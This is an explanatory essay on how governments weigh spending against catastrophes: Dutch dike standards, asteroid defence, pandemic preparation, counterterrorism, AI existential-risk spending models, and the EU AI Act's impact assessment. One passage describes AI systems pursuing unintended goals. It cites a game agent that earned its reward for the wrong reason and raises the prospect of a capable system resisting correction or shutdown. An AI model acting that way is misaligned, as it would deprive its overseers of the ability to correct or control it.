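Tide records since 1888 showed that the chance of the sea reaching a given level falls by a constant proportion with each extra centimetre. Suppose that a flood destroys everything behind the dike. In the simplest version of the model, raising the dike by X metres gives

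cost of building = fixed cost + k × X

expected future losses = p × V × e^(−aX) ÷ r

where k is the cost per metre, p is the present yearly chance of a flood, V is the value of what it would destroy, a measures how quickly the chance falls with height, and r is the discount rate minus the growth rate of wealth. The total is lowest when the last centimetre costs exactly as much as it saves:

X = (1/a) × ln(p × V × a ÷ (r × k))

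Van Dantzig's most pessimistic values were p = 0.38%, V = 10 billion guilders, k = 42 million guilders, r = 2% and a = 2.6. With these values, the dikes should be raised by about 1.8 metres, or nearly 2.5 metres after allowing for sinking land and losses other than property. He thought about 1.75 metres would be safe enough, because the values were unlikely to all be at their worst.

He declined to put a price on a life. He wrote that the state's spending to save lives varied too much to be a guide and was highest where a danger appealed to the public imagination. Instead he doubled the property loss to cover deaths, disease and disorder, and said that the authorities, not scientists, should choose the multiplier. According to Bos and Zwaneveld, he and a colleague rejected a low value of €45,000 a death, in today's currency, because it would have justified only about 3 more centimetres of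 dike. Doubling the losses implied a value of about €450,000 a death.

The best height isn't very sensitive to the choice of multiplier. With an a of 2.6, each extra 27 centimetres of height halves the chance of a flood, so doubling the loss raises the best height by only 27 centimetres, and multiplying the loss by ten raises it by 89. The expected loss from floods doesn't depend on an extreme tail, unlike the expected loss from the fat-tailed catastrophes that worried Weitzman.

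The 1953 flood did more than any formula to persuade the Dutch to spend money on flood protection. In 1954 the economist Jan Tinbergen compared damming the inlets with raising the dikes. He estimated that the dams would cost the equivalent of €515 million and the dikes €700 million, after subtracting side benefits such as shorter journeys and less salt in farmland. He left out the environment and didn't price the extra safety, but noted that the dams would pay for themselves if they soon prevented one flood like that of 1953. The dams eventually cost about €5 billion, several times his estimate, mainly because the public insisted on keeping one inlet open to protect its wildlife and fishing.

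Van Dantzig's method had a clearer effect on the safety standards. The dikes around central Holland, the richest and most crowded region, had to withstand a water level with a 1-in-10,000 chance of occurring each year. Other regions later got lower standards, from 1 in 1,250 to 1 in 4,000.

Van Dantzig's method also had a flaw. His formula returns a dike to the same flood probability after each investment, but the acceptable probability should fall as the economy grows, because a flood would destroy more houses and factories behind the dike. Eijgenraam's *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* therefore calls the method "incomplete and wrong" when the economy grows.

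A second Delta Commission recommended making every standard ten times stricter, but a corrected version of the analysis later found that stricter standards were worth their cost in only three regions. The government accepted this finding in 2014. Bos and Zwaneveld credit the analysis with saving €7.8 billion, but they work for the government bureau that checks such analyses, so they have some interest in the answer.

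Since January 2017, Dutch law has combined this economic optimum with a minimum for each person. Nobody behind the dikes should face more than a 1-in-100,000 chance a year of drowning in a flood, according to the Delta Programme's *What are the consequences of the new policy*. Suppose that half the residents would get away before a flood, and that 2% of those who remained would die. Each resident's risk is then 1% of the chance of a flood, so that chance may not exceed 1 in 1,000:

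| | Economic optimum | Needed to protect each person | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 1 in 300 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| City | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 30,000 |

The farmers get more protection than a cost-benefit test would justify, because the government decided that people in sparsely populated areas shouldn't face much greater danger than others. Before the change, the trade website Dutch Water Sector reported that more than 200 stretches of dike would get standards ranging from 1 in 300 to 1 in 1,000,000.

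The law also requires whoever manages a dike to report on its condition every twelve years and propose repairs if it fails the standard. The central government can pay half the cost of reinforcing most major dikes, with the regional water authorities together paying 40% and the local authority the remaining 10%. The Expertise Network for Flood Protection's *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2016) calls the question of how safe is safe enough "an eminently societal and political issue" that no calculation can settle.

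### Asteroids

In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of near-Earth asteroids and comets 140 metres or more across by 2020, but provided little money at first. Serious work on deflecting an asteroid began in 2015, two years after a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path.

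Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, worked out what this spending implies about the value of an American life. Her calculation goes as follows:

- The yearly chance of a collision that might end civilisation is 1 in 700,000. The chance of one large enough to destroy a city is 1 in 20,000, and the United States covers 2% of the Earth's surface. She adds 1/700,000 to 2% of 1/20,000 and gets 2.4 in a million.
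- She guesses that NASA's work has halved this risk. Over ten years, that removes a 12-in-a-million chance of disaster.
- For 340 million Americans, this comes to about 4,100 expected deaths prevented.
- The work cost about $3 billion, on a generous estimate, or roughly $0.75 million for each death.

She compares this with a benchmark of $7.5 million, ten times as much. But her calculation treats an asteroid that could destroy one city as if it would kill every American. Counting only civilisation-ending collisions lowers the number of prevented deaths to about 2,400 and raises the implied value to $1.2 million.

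The guess that NASA halved the risk then matters even more, because the 2022 test was on an asteroid only large enough to destroy a city. If NASA's work has cut the chance of a civilisation-ending collision by only 5%, the implied value of a life is about $12 million, and the spending no longer looks low. Two of Chevalier's other choices raise the implied value. She counts only ten years of a reduction that she describes as permanent, and she counts only American lives. Counting all 8 billion people, with the risk halved, gives about $50,000 a life.

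Chevalier also has to assume that further spending would reduce the risk as cheaply as the first $3 billion did. Otherwise, a low cost per life may only mean that NASA found a cheap way to reduce the risk. A government that buys a vaccine for $100 per life saved doesn't necessarily value a life at only $100. She acknowledges this but still thinks spending is probably low by the usual standards.

Public indifference doesn't explain it. In a 2023 survey she cites, 60% of Americans gave asteroid defence the highest priority, and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing, perhaps because they would share in the protection without paying.

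### Pandemics

Two years before Covid-19, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018) estimated in *Pandemic risk* that the expected losses from pandemic influenza were 720,000 deaths and $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of the world's income. They used the record since the 1700s and insurers' models to estimate how often pandemics of each severity would occur. Earlier studies had mostly counted lost income, which would have come to only about $80 billion a year.

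Most of the expected loss came from rare, severe pandemics, so nearly all of it was invisible in an ordinary year. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also made the argument to the general public in *Using the lessons of economics to stop global pandemics before they start*, which cites a US National Academy of Medicine report concluding that policymakers paid too little attention to a risk of this size.

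But a finance minister couldn't have used their figure to decide what to spend. A loss of $500 billion a year justifies spending only on measures that would reduce it by more than they cost, and Fan and colleagues didn't evaluate any. Van Dantzig's model, by contrast, compared the cost of each extra metre of dike with the losses it would prevent.

After Covid-19, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) proposed and evaluated building spare vaccine factories in advance, in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*. The factories would be able to supply 70% of the world's people with six months of full production. They would cost $60 billion at first and $5 billion a year afterwards, and would start production once regulators had approved a vaccine. Governments already rush to build factories once a pandemic begins, so the benefit of having them ready is that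 the vaccination campaign would finish about seven months sooner.

Glennerster and colleagues used records since 1600 to estimate the relative frequency of mild and severe epidemics, and data from the last 20 years to estimate how often epidemics occur overall. They estimated a 1% chance each year of a pandemic at least as severe as Covid-19. Valuing a life at $1.3 million, a worldwide average, they put the expected losses from all future pandemics at $17.8 trillion in present value. The factories would prevent about $540 billion of losses in the next pandemic alone, for a net gain of more than $500 billion.

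This gain stayed above $288 billion after halving the chance of a pandemic, raising the discount rate from 4% to 6%, or assuming that vaccines could relieve only 30% of the harm. These changes were made one at a time, however, and several of the original assumptions could be wrong together. The estimate also capped the severity of a pandemic at the highest credible toll for the 1918 flu. Removing the cap raised the gain to nearly $1.3 trillion, so the fat tail matters a great deal even here.

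Each country has a reason to let others pay, since spare factories anywhere shorten the wait for everyone. But by their estimate, the United States would gain $61 billion by preparing alone, and Brazil $15 billion. Free riding can therefore explain why governments build too little for the world, but not why a rich country would build too little for itself.

US policy has since moved away from part of this plan. About a third of the proposed capacity would make mRNA vaccines, which manufacturers can adapt quickly to a new virus. In August 2025 the US health department said it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. It cited doubts about how well such vaccines work against respiratory infections, not a comparison of costs with expected losses.

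### Terrorism after 2001

By 2010 the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, used break-even analysis to ask how many attacks this money would have to stop:

attacks a year = yearly cost ÷ (loss from each attack × share of the risk removed)

They assumed that the extra spending removed half the risk. It would then be worth its cost only if terrorists, facing no security measures at all, would carry out this many attacks:

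| Type of attack | Loss from each | Attacks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 3 every 4 years |
| Nuclear bomb at a major port | $1 trillion | 1 every 7 years |
| Nuclear bomb in central New York | $5 trillion | 1 every 33 years |

Mueller and Stewart thought these numbers implausibly high. They counted 54 cases of Islamist terrorists who planned or carried out violence in the United States after 2001. The terrorists killed 19 Americans in twelve years, and few of their plots could have caused $500 million in damage.

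We can't tell how many deaths the security measures prevented by counting those that occurred despite them. The Cato Institute's *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2017) has this problem when it compares the 4,800 deaths a year that the spending would have to prevent with the seven a year that Islamist terrorists caused. Mueller and Stewart make a better argument when they point out that few plots appeared in the months after September 2001, before most of the new measures were in place. They also doubt that officials have foiled large plots in secret, since police usually publicise their successes.

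Another objection is that the analysis should account for fear. A study for the Department of Homeland Security suggested valuing a death from terrorism at twice the usual figure. Doubling the value would not justify most of the spending, because deaths made up only $20 billion of the $200 billion loss in 2001. The wars that followed are a stronger objection. If stopping an attack also prevents a war, the benefit could be far larger than any in the table, although after 2001 the country paid for both the security and the wars.

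Mueller and Stewart's case is weakest in the bottom row of the table. If the yearly chance of a nuclear bomb in New York would be 3% without the spending, the spending breaks even on that threat alone. They consider such a bomb very unlikely and may well be right, but the record of past attacks can't confirm this.

Their method works better for comparing security measures. The FBI's $3 billion counterterrorism budget would break even if an attack like that of 2001 would otherwise occur once in 60 years and the FBI removed 90% of that risk. Air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much and, in the researchers' view, removed almost no risk. Stronger cockpit doors easily justified their cost. An official could therefore move money from scanners to the FBI without knowing the chance of an attack.

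### Why the Dutch used the calculation

Four cases can't isolate a cause, but they count against some simple explanations:

| | Recent disaster | Record of frequency | Responsible agency | Legal limit on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch floods | Yes | Good | Yes | Yes |
| Asteroids | No | Good | Yes | No, only a search target |
| Pandemics | Yes, since 2020 | Rough | Many, in different countries | No |
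| Terrorism | Yes | Poor | Yes | No |

A recent disaster leads governments to spend money, but not necessarily to work out how much protection is worth buying. The flood of 1953 and the attacks of 2001 both led to enormous programmes, but only the Dutch did this calculation for theirs. Good data doesn't guarantee adequate funding either. The danger from asteroids is among the easiest to estimate, yet Congress underfunded the search for them for years.

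Having an agency in charge also explains little by itself about how well a risk is analysed. In 2010 a National Research Council committee called the Department of Homeland Security's methods for natural hazards "near state of the art", but found that the same department had no adequate ones for terrorism. Terrorism is harder to analyse because it lacks the long record that storms leave, and because terrorists can pick another target when a government strengthens its defences.

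The Dutch law helped because it set a limit on risk, required action and provided a way to pay for it. Congress, by contrast, gave NASA a target for finding asteroids without the money to meet it. But the Dutch legal standards came after Van Dantzig's calculation, so they better explain why the calculation remained influential than why officials first listened to him.

A likelier reason is that officials had asked him. The head of a government-backed hydraulic laboratory brought him the problem eight months after the flood, while the Commission was still deciding what to build, and he answered with a height in metres that engineers could use. Mueller and Stewart, by contrast, told officials that they had been overspending for a decade. Glennerster and colleagues came closest to the Dutch example because they proposed a specific purchase and gave a price, but no single government is responsible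 for vaccinating the world.

The Dutch calculation was also harder to manipulate. Doubling the expected damage would justify only another 27 centimetres of dike. With terrorism, an official can justify the whole $75 billion by raising the assumed yearly chance of a nuclear attack on New York from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 100, and nobody can prove the higher figure wrong.

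## Calculations of how much to spend against AI catastrophe

Several economists and philosophers have calculated how much to spend on reducing the chance that AI will kill billions of people, although that chance is as hard to check as the chance of a nuclear attack on New York.

They have two main dangers in mind. People could use an advanced AI system to do harm, for instance by designing a virus deadlier than smallpox. Or the system could act on a goal its developers never intended. Developers train these systems by rewarding good results, and a system can earn the reward for the wrong reason. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to finish a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and kept going right. That error is harmless in a game, but a much more capable system with the wrong goal might resist attempts to correct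 it or switch it off.

### A $400 billion programme

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing them. They count only American lives, and about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. They don't rely on the well-known philosophical argument that extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives. A government that followed that argument would demand almost any sacrifice from living people for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction, and voters would remove it from office.

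They start with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from an engineered pandemic and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. Together these make a 17% chance of disaster in a century, or about 1.85% in a decade. They assume that each disaster would kill at least 5 billion of the world's nearly 9 billion people. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

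Suppose that a programme lowers the chance of a catastrophe in the next decade by 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death falls by five-ninths of that, or about 0.055 points:

0.055% × 330 million people = 181,500 expected deaths prevented

181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 = $646 billion

The programme would cost less than $400 billion, so it passes the cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley chose most of these inputs to make the test hard to pass. The $7 million was the Department of Transportation's lowest value of a statistical life, and 7% was the highest official discount rate. They also assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. With the department's central value of $11.8 million, a 3% rate and a cut of 0.5 points, which they think more likely, the benefit is about $8 trillion.

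The estimate that the programme would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is much harder to defend than the other inputs. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit what we know about our own, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That may be true, but it only restates the estimate. The programme needs a cut of about 0.06 points to break even.

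AI also accounts for very little of the cost. The items they list add up to about $320 billion, of which about $300 billion is for pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety research and governance. They argue that the pandemic measures are worth funding even if they only prevent another Covid-19, which cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate. Lowering the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. A reader could therefore accept the case for most of the programme without learning whether the AI spending is justified.

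Break-even analysis can test the AI money separately:

$10 billion ÷ $646 billion × 0.1 points = 0.0015 points, or about 1 in 65,000

If Ord is right about the risk, $10 billion would have to reduce it by only about one part in 700 to be worth spending, though nobody has shown that the money would achieve that reduction.

### A rule for the best amount to spend

A programme can pass a cost-benefit test and still be far too small. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks what share of national income would be best to spend on reducing the risk. He points to Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of a year's output. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American's share of a year's output.

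His model has one representative person, who spends x on reducing the risk from AI and consumes the rest of her income, c. The chance that AI kills everyone is p(x), which falls as she spends more. If she survives, the rest of her life is worth L in wellbeing. She chooses x to get the most from

u(c) + (1 − p(x)) × L

where u(c) is the wellbeing she gets from consuming c. She should keep spending until one more dollar costs her as much wellbeing now as it adds by making survival more likely:

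u′(c) = −p′(x) × L

Here u′(c) is the wellbeing from her last dollar of consumption, and −p′(x) is how far her last dollar of safety spending lowers the risk. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c gives

x ÷ c = [−p′(x) × x ÷ p(x)] × p(x) × [L ÷ (u′(c) × c)]

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it is at least 0.01. He takes the risk to be 1%, and $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year:

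0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%

To improve on this rough estimate of the share of national income to spend, he lets effectiveness change with the amount spent. In his baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's national income would remove a quarter of it. The best policy in his model is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Giving weight to one future generation the size of the present one raises the best spending level to 29.5%.

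Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random from wide ranges. The optimal amount to spend averaged 8.1% of income a year. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because even the first dollar bought less than a dollar's worth of safety. His baseline calculation also gives zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is a fifth as effective.

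The larger figures, however, don't fit Jones's own valuation of the risk. He calculates that eliminating all the removable risk would be worth about 60% of one year's income. Spending 15.8% of income each year for ten years would cost 158% of one year's income and remove only two-thirds of that risk. The March 2025 draft appears to measure spending in decades of income and the value of life in single years of income, which makes safety look ten times cheaper than it is.

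When both are measured in years, the first 1% of a year's income would buy safety worth about 0.4%, so the best amount to spend at Jones's baseline is nothing. Spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, with his other inputs unchanged, the best amount is about 8% of income a year. The rough figure of 1.8% still holds as a total for the whole ten years, which is 0.18% a year, or about $50 billion for the United States. That is close to the $40 billion a year in Shulman and Thornley's programme, but Jones's main claim, that very large spending is justified, requires a higher risk or more effective spending than he assumed.

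### How likely people think the catastrophe is

Published estimates of the risk differ widely, partly because they cover different events and periods:

| Who | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI within a century | 10% |
| Joseph Carlsmith, 2021 | The same, before 2070 | More than 10% |
| AI researchers, surveyed in 2023 | Extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of power over the future | 5% or 10% (medians) |
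| AI experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | The same | 0.38% (median) |

Superforecasters are people who have predicted ordinary political and economic events unusually well, but nobody has such a record for extinctions. All of these estimates also predate today's AI systems, so the same people might give different estimates now.

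The two medians in the third row come from differently worded questions in a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. Researchers gave a median of 5% when asked about any future advance in AI, and 10% when asked about a narrower category, disasters that happen because people can't control AI. They can't both be right, since part of a risk is never larger than the whole. When the tournament's organisers questioned members of the public, the typical answer was a few percent if people had to give a percentage, but below one in a million if they gave odds after seeing examples of other rare events.

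In slides for his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, lists biases that could distort such surveys, including the availability heuristic and a tendency to give answers that are too close together. He also quotes critics of the survey. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt calls it part of a "well-funded panic campaign". Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, complains more mildly that the questions are about how much to worry rather than how to manage particular risks. Neither complaint shows that the true risk is low. But AI experts may be no better at distinguishing a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk than the students who overestimated deaths from botulism were at judging very small numbers.

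### Which inputs change the answer

The benefit of Shulman and Thornley's programme responds to changes in its inputs as follows:

| Change | Benefit |
|---|---|
| None | $646 billion |
| Discount rate of 2% instead of 7% | $1.04 trillion |
| Value of a life of $16.5 million instead of $7 million | $1.5 trillion |
| Risk falls by 0.5 points instead of 0.1 | $3.2 trillion |
| Risk falls by 0.01 points instead of 0.1 | $65 billion |

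The choice of discount rate matters far less here than it did for carbon dioxide, because the benefit comes within ten years. Raising the rate from 2% to 7% cuts the benefit's present value by only 38%. Moving from one end of the Department of Transportation's range for the value of a life to the other, from about $7 million to $16.5 million, changes the result by a factor of 2.4.

Estimates of the probability differ much more. Ord's is about 26 times the superforecasters', and Chevalier notes that some experts put the chance of extinction from AI as low as that of a devastating asteroid. Effectiveness is even less certain, because no government has run a large programme of this kind and measured its effect on the risk. The probability also limits how effective a programme can be. If the combined risk were a tenth of Shulman and Thornley's figure, their programme would have to remove more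 than half of it to cut it by 0.1 percentage points.

A small programme can be justified despite this uncertainty. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at about 0.05% a decade, so the $10 billion for AI would have to remove roughly 3% of the risk to break even. That is much harder than removing one part in 700, but still plausible. The evidence can't support such a definite conclusion about spending several percent of national income, because the best amount rises from zero to 8% as the risk rises from 1% to 5%.

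### One country's money and everyone's risk

Chevalier accepts that society should spend significantly more against AI catastrophe, but doubts that the usual monetary value of a life can be used to calculate how much. Jones has to assume that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Chevalier points out that people may not see extinction that way, and that some philosophers don't think it would be bad at all.

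Most people would probably err in the other direction. Jones remarks in an earlier paper that many people would rather have 10% of humanity die for certain than face a 10% chance that everyone dies, even though each person's risk of death is the same in both cases. If they are right, adding up individual deaths undervalues preventing extinction. The sum is best read as a valuation of the threat to people now alive, which is all Shulman and Thornley need for their argument.

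Chevalier's other objection is that the benefits of making AI safer are shared more widely than those of pandemic measures. When Americans stayed at home during the pandemic, they mainly protected themselves and each other, and a government that pays for vaccines can give its own citizens the first doses. A country that makes AI safer protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing, so Chevalier thinks governments will be tempted to leave the cost to others, as most have done with asteroids. She adds that in 2025 Congress and the president kept up planned spending on asteroids while cutting spending on AI risk.

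Free riding makes countries likely to spend too little, but the spending can still be worth its cost to a single country. Shulman and Thornley's programme passes their cost-benefit test even though they count no benefit to foreigners. If countries shared the costs, they could justify spending more. A $1 trillion measure that lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would fail the test for the United States alone but could pass for a group of countries.

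Chevalier's more serious worry is that other countries might respond in ways that raise the risk. If the United States slowed its AI companies, poorer countries with more to gain from fast growth might speed up. An analyst who ignored their response would overestimate how much the slowdown reduced the risk, and changing the value assigned to a life would not correct the error.

### Whether safety can be bought without slowing down

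Jones treats safety as something a government can buy while AI develops at its own pace. Lashkari doubts that the two can be separated, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. The economist Gans, who heard Jones present the paper, says that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI down dramatically, and that nobody will do it because AI is too valuable.

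Gans overstates this. Governments can fund research on how AI systems work internally, or on how to train them to do what people intend, without delaying anyone. But that research may not be enough, and nobody could usefully spend several percent of national income on it within a year, since too few people know how to do it. Large reductions in risk may require companies to wait, in which case people would give up economic growth and medical progress.

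Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, had already asked how much risk that growth could justify. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. In his simplest model, people should keep using it until

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

An American year of life is now worth about six times yearly consumption. At these rates people should run the AI until it is worth ten times. How long that takes depends on η, the Ramsey rule's measure of how fast extra income loses its value:

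| η | Years of use | Growth in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should never turn the AI on, whichever of these values is right. Jones says he made up both risks to illustrate the trade-off. He finds more generally that people who are already comfortable should risk very little for more money. If η is 2, even unlimited consumption would justify only about a 7% chance of extinction.

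If AI also halved the yearly death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk at an η of 2 would rise from 5% to 29%. Extra income benefits people less as they get richer, but in Jones's model an extra year of life directly offsets a year lost to extinction.

Both of Jones's papers leave out what people might learn by waiting. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) study a technology that may turn out to be harmful, in a way that people can't fully undo. They find that it can be best to adopt it slowly, even when its expected benefits are large. Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of bringing $1 trillion a year for 20 years and a 10% chance of causing $150 trillion of damage:

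Adopt now: 0.9 × $20 trillion − 0.1 × $150 trillion = $3 trillion

Wait two years and learn which it is: 0.9 × $18 trillion = $16.2 trillion

The technology passes an ordinary cost-benefit test today, but adopting it now instead of waiting two years forgoes $13.2 trillion. The case for delay depends on what researchers would do with that time, because if nobody learns anything, waiting lowers the expected value from $3 trillion to $1.2 trillion.

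Lashkari also asks whether governments should plan for the worst plausible probability when they can't settle on one. This is no more help here than it was with failed monsoons, because governments don't know how well safety spending works either. For a government that has heard estimates from 0.1% to 10%, the worst case is a 10% risk that money can't reduce, and a government that planned only for that would spend nothing. Planning for the worst would favour more spending if the government were unsure only about the probability.

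### Counting the people who die during a delay

The strongest recent argument against a long delay in developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped make AI catastrophe a serious subject. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might find cures for ageing and most diseases.

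He assumes that people now have 40 more years to live on average. If medicine could keep everybody's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching superintelligence immediately, with a chance x of killing everyone, then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

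These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom doesn't recommend a launch at 97%, because people could wait for safety research to lower the risk. He calculates how long they should wait, depending on the risk today and the share of it that research removes each year:

| Risk removed each year | Starting risk of 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
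| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

In the model, each person has about a 2.5% chance of dying during a year's wait, so waiting is worthwhile only while a year of research raises the chance of a successful launch by more than that proportion. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, launching is the better choice under the model once the risk has dropped to about 19%, a level few people would call safe.

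Discounting matters much more here than in Shulman and Thornley's calculation, and a higher rate favours caution, the opposite of its usual effect, because the reward for taking the risk lies in the distant future. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life count as about 33, and the 40 years people already expect count as about 18. The highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch therefore falls from 97% to about 44%. If the risk starts at 50% and research removes 1% of it a year, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years.

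Bostrom's more practical suggestion is often to move quickly until the AI system exists, then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. He thinks safety research will go fastest once researchers can study the actual system. Tests during the pause would show whether to launch or keep working. He warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. He also notes that people who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from an early launch, while people with long and comfortable lives ahead have more reason to wait.

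In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024), Houlden tested shorter pauses in an extended version of Jones's growth model. A six-month pause that lowered the yearly risk from 1% to 0.9% helped only if extra income kept much of its value as people grew richer. In most cases, the pause did slightly more harm than good because it delayed growth. Houlden later found an error in his calculation of the best length for a pause, and the corrected version favours some pauses he had initially ruled out.

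In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls arguments for speed like those in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In a LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper, a reader objected that besides the length and quality of their own lives, people care about their children's happiness and don't want the world to end. Bostrom agreed that concern for children favours waiting, but replied that concern for ageing parents favours speed.

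Bostrom notes that his paper considers only people alive now. In 2003 he had argued that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely, because so many people might live in the future. A government could find his limits on acceptable risk too high even if it counted only people alive now. A 97% risk would mean giving people a 3% chance of 1,400 more years and otherwise taking the 40 they have, and most people refuse a coin toss that would either double the rest of their lives or kill them. When Bostrom gives extra years less weight as lives get longer, he recommends longer waits.

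Others want a much longer delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a research group whose staff include a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed holding off superintelligence until 2040. Suppose it would otherwise arrive in 2030 and immediately end all deaths. By Bostrom's count, ten years of waiting would cost

170,000 deaths × 3,652 days = about 620 million deaths

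That is 7.6% of the world's 8.2 billion people, so the delay would break even if it lowered the chance of extinction by 7.6 percentage points. Depending on which median estimate from AI researchers is used, the delay would have to remove most of the risk or more than all of it. But if superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of those deaths in its first decade, because new treatments need trials and factories, the delay would break even by lowering the risk by less than 0.8 points.

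## How governments have weighed the costs and benefits of AI rules

In writing rules for AI, officials have mostly estimated what companies would pay to comply, and have described the harms they hope to prevent without putting numbers on them. Governments have written these rules without calculations like those by Jones or by Shulman and Thornley.

### The European Union's estimate of 2021

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed what became the EU's AI Act. Under the proposal, developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, would have to check their training data, keep records, inform users, allow for human oversight and make the systems accurate and robust.

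To price these duties, the analysts behind the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) estimated how long each task takes and multiplied the time by average wages. For a system that costs €170,000 to develop, they got:

| Duty | Cost per system |
|---|---|
| Checking data | €2,763 |
| Keeping records | €4,390 |
| Informing users | €3,627 |
| Total | €10,780 |

They assumed that developers would do about a third of this work anyway, which left €6,000 to €7,000. They excluded €10,733 for accuracy and robustness because any competent developer already pays for that, and €7,764 for human oversight because that cost falls on the system's users.

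The analysts then took 4% to 5% of €65 billion, the highest forecast for AI investment in the EU in 2025, and estimated that compliance would cost about €3 billion if every system had to comply. They expected 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk, so they estimated the cost at €100 million to €500 million a year. Verifying that systems met the rules would add about €100 million.

They made no such calculation for the harms. The draft's table of benefits, reproduced in the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), lists the value of "fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights" as "Not quantifiable", meaning "impossible to calculate". The Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) includes several numbers in its paragraph on costs but none in its paragraph on benefits.

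The Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks the Commission's drafts, much as OIRA checks those of US agencies. It rejected the first draft in December 2020 and accepted a second in March 2021. Both times it complained about the cost figures, but it did not ask for an estimate of the harm in either published opinion.

"Impossible" is too strong for physical injuries, since regulators have priced workplace accidents for decades. One of the Commission's own examples was such an accident, in which a factory robot hurts a worker because its designers told it only to work as fast as possible. Violations of rights are harder to price, and the Commission seems to have objected in principle to pricing them. It gave the example of recruitment software that is profitable only if its developer doesn't have to stop it from discriminating against women. In that case, it wrote, the right not to suffer discrimination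 should prevail over the lost business.

A footnote did include a figure for one benefit. European Parliament researchers had estimated that a common EU framework for AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP by 2030, compared with separate national rules. That gain comes from sparing companies 27 sets of rules, so the estimate doesn't measure the harm a framework would prevent.

When choosing between versions of the law, the Commission judged that regulating every AI system would protect people better than regulating only high-risk ones. It rejected the stricter version because compliance would cost about €3 billion, and verification another €1 billion to €3 billion, for "no or only small additional benefits". That judgment about the benefits may be right, since most AI systems can do little damage, but the Commission had no estimate of them to compare with the additional cost.

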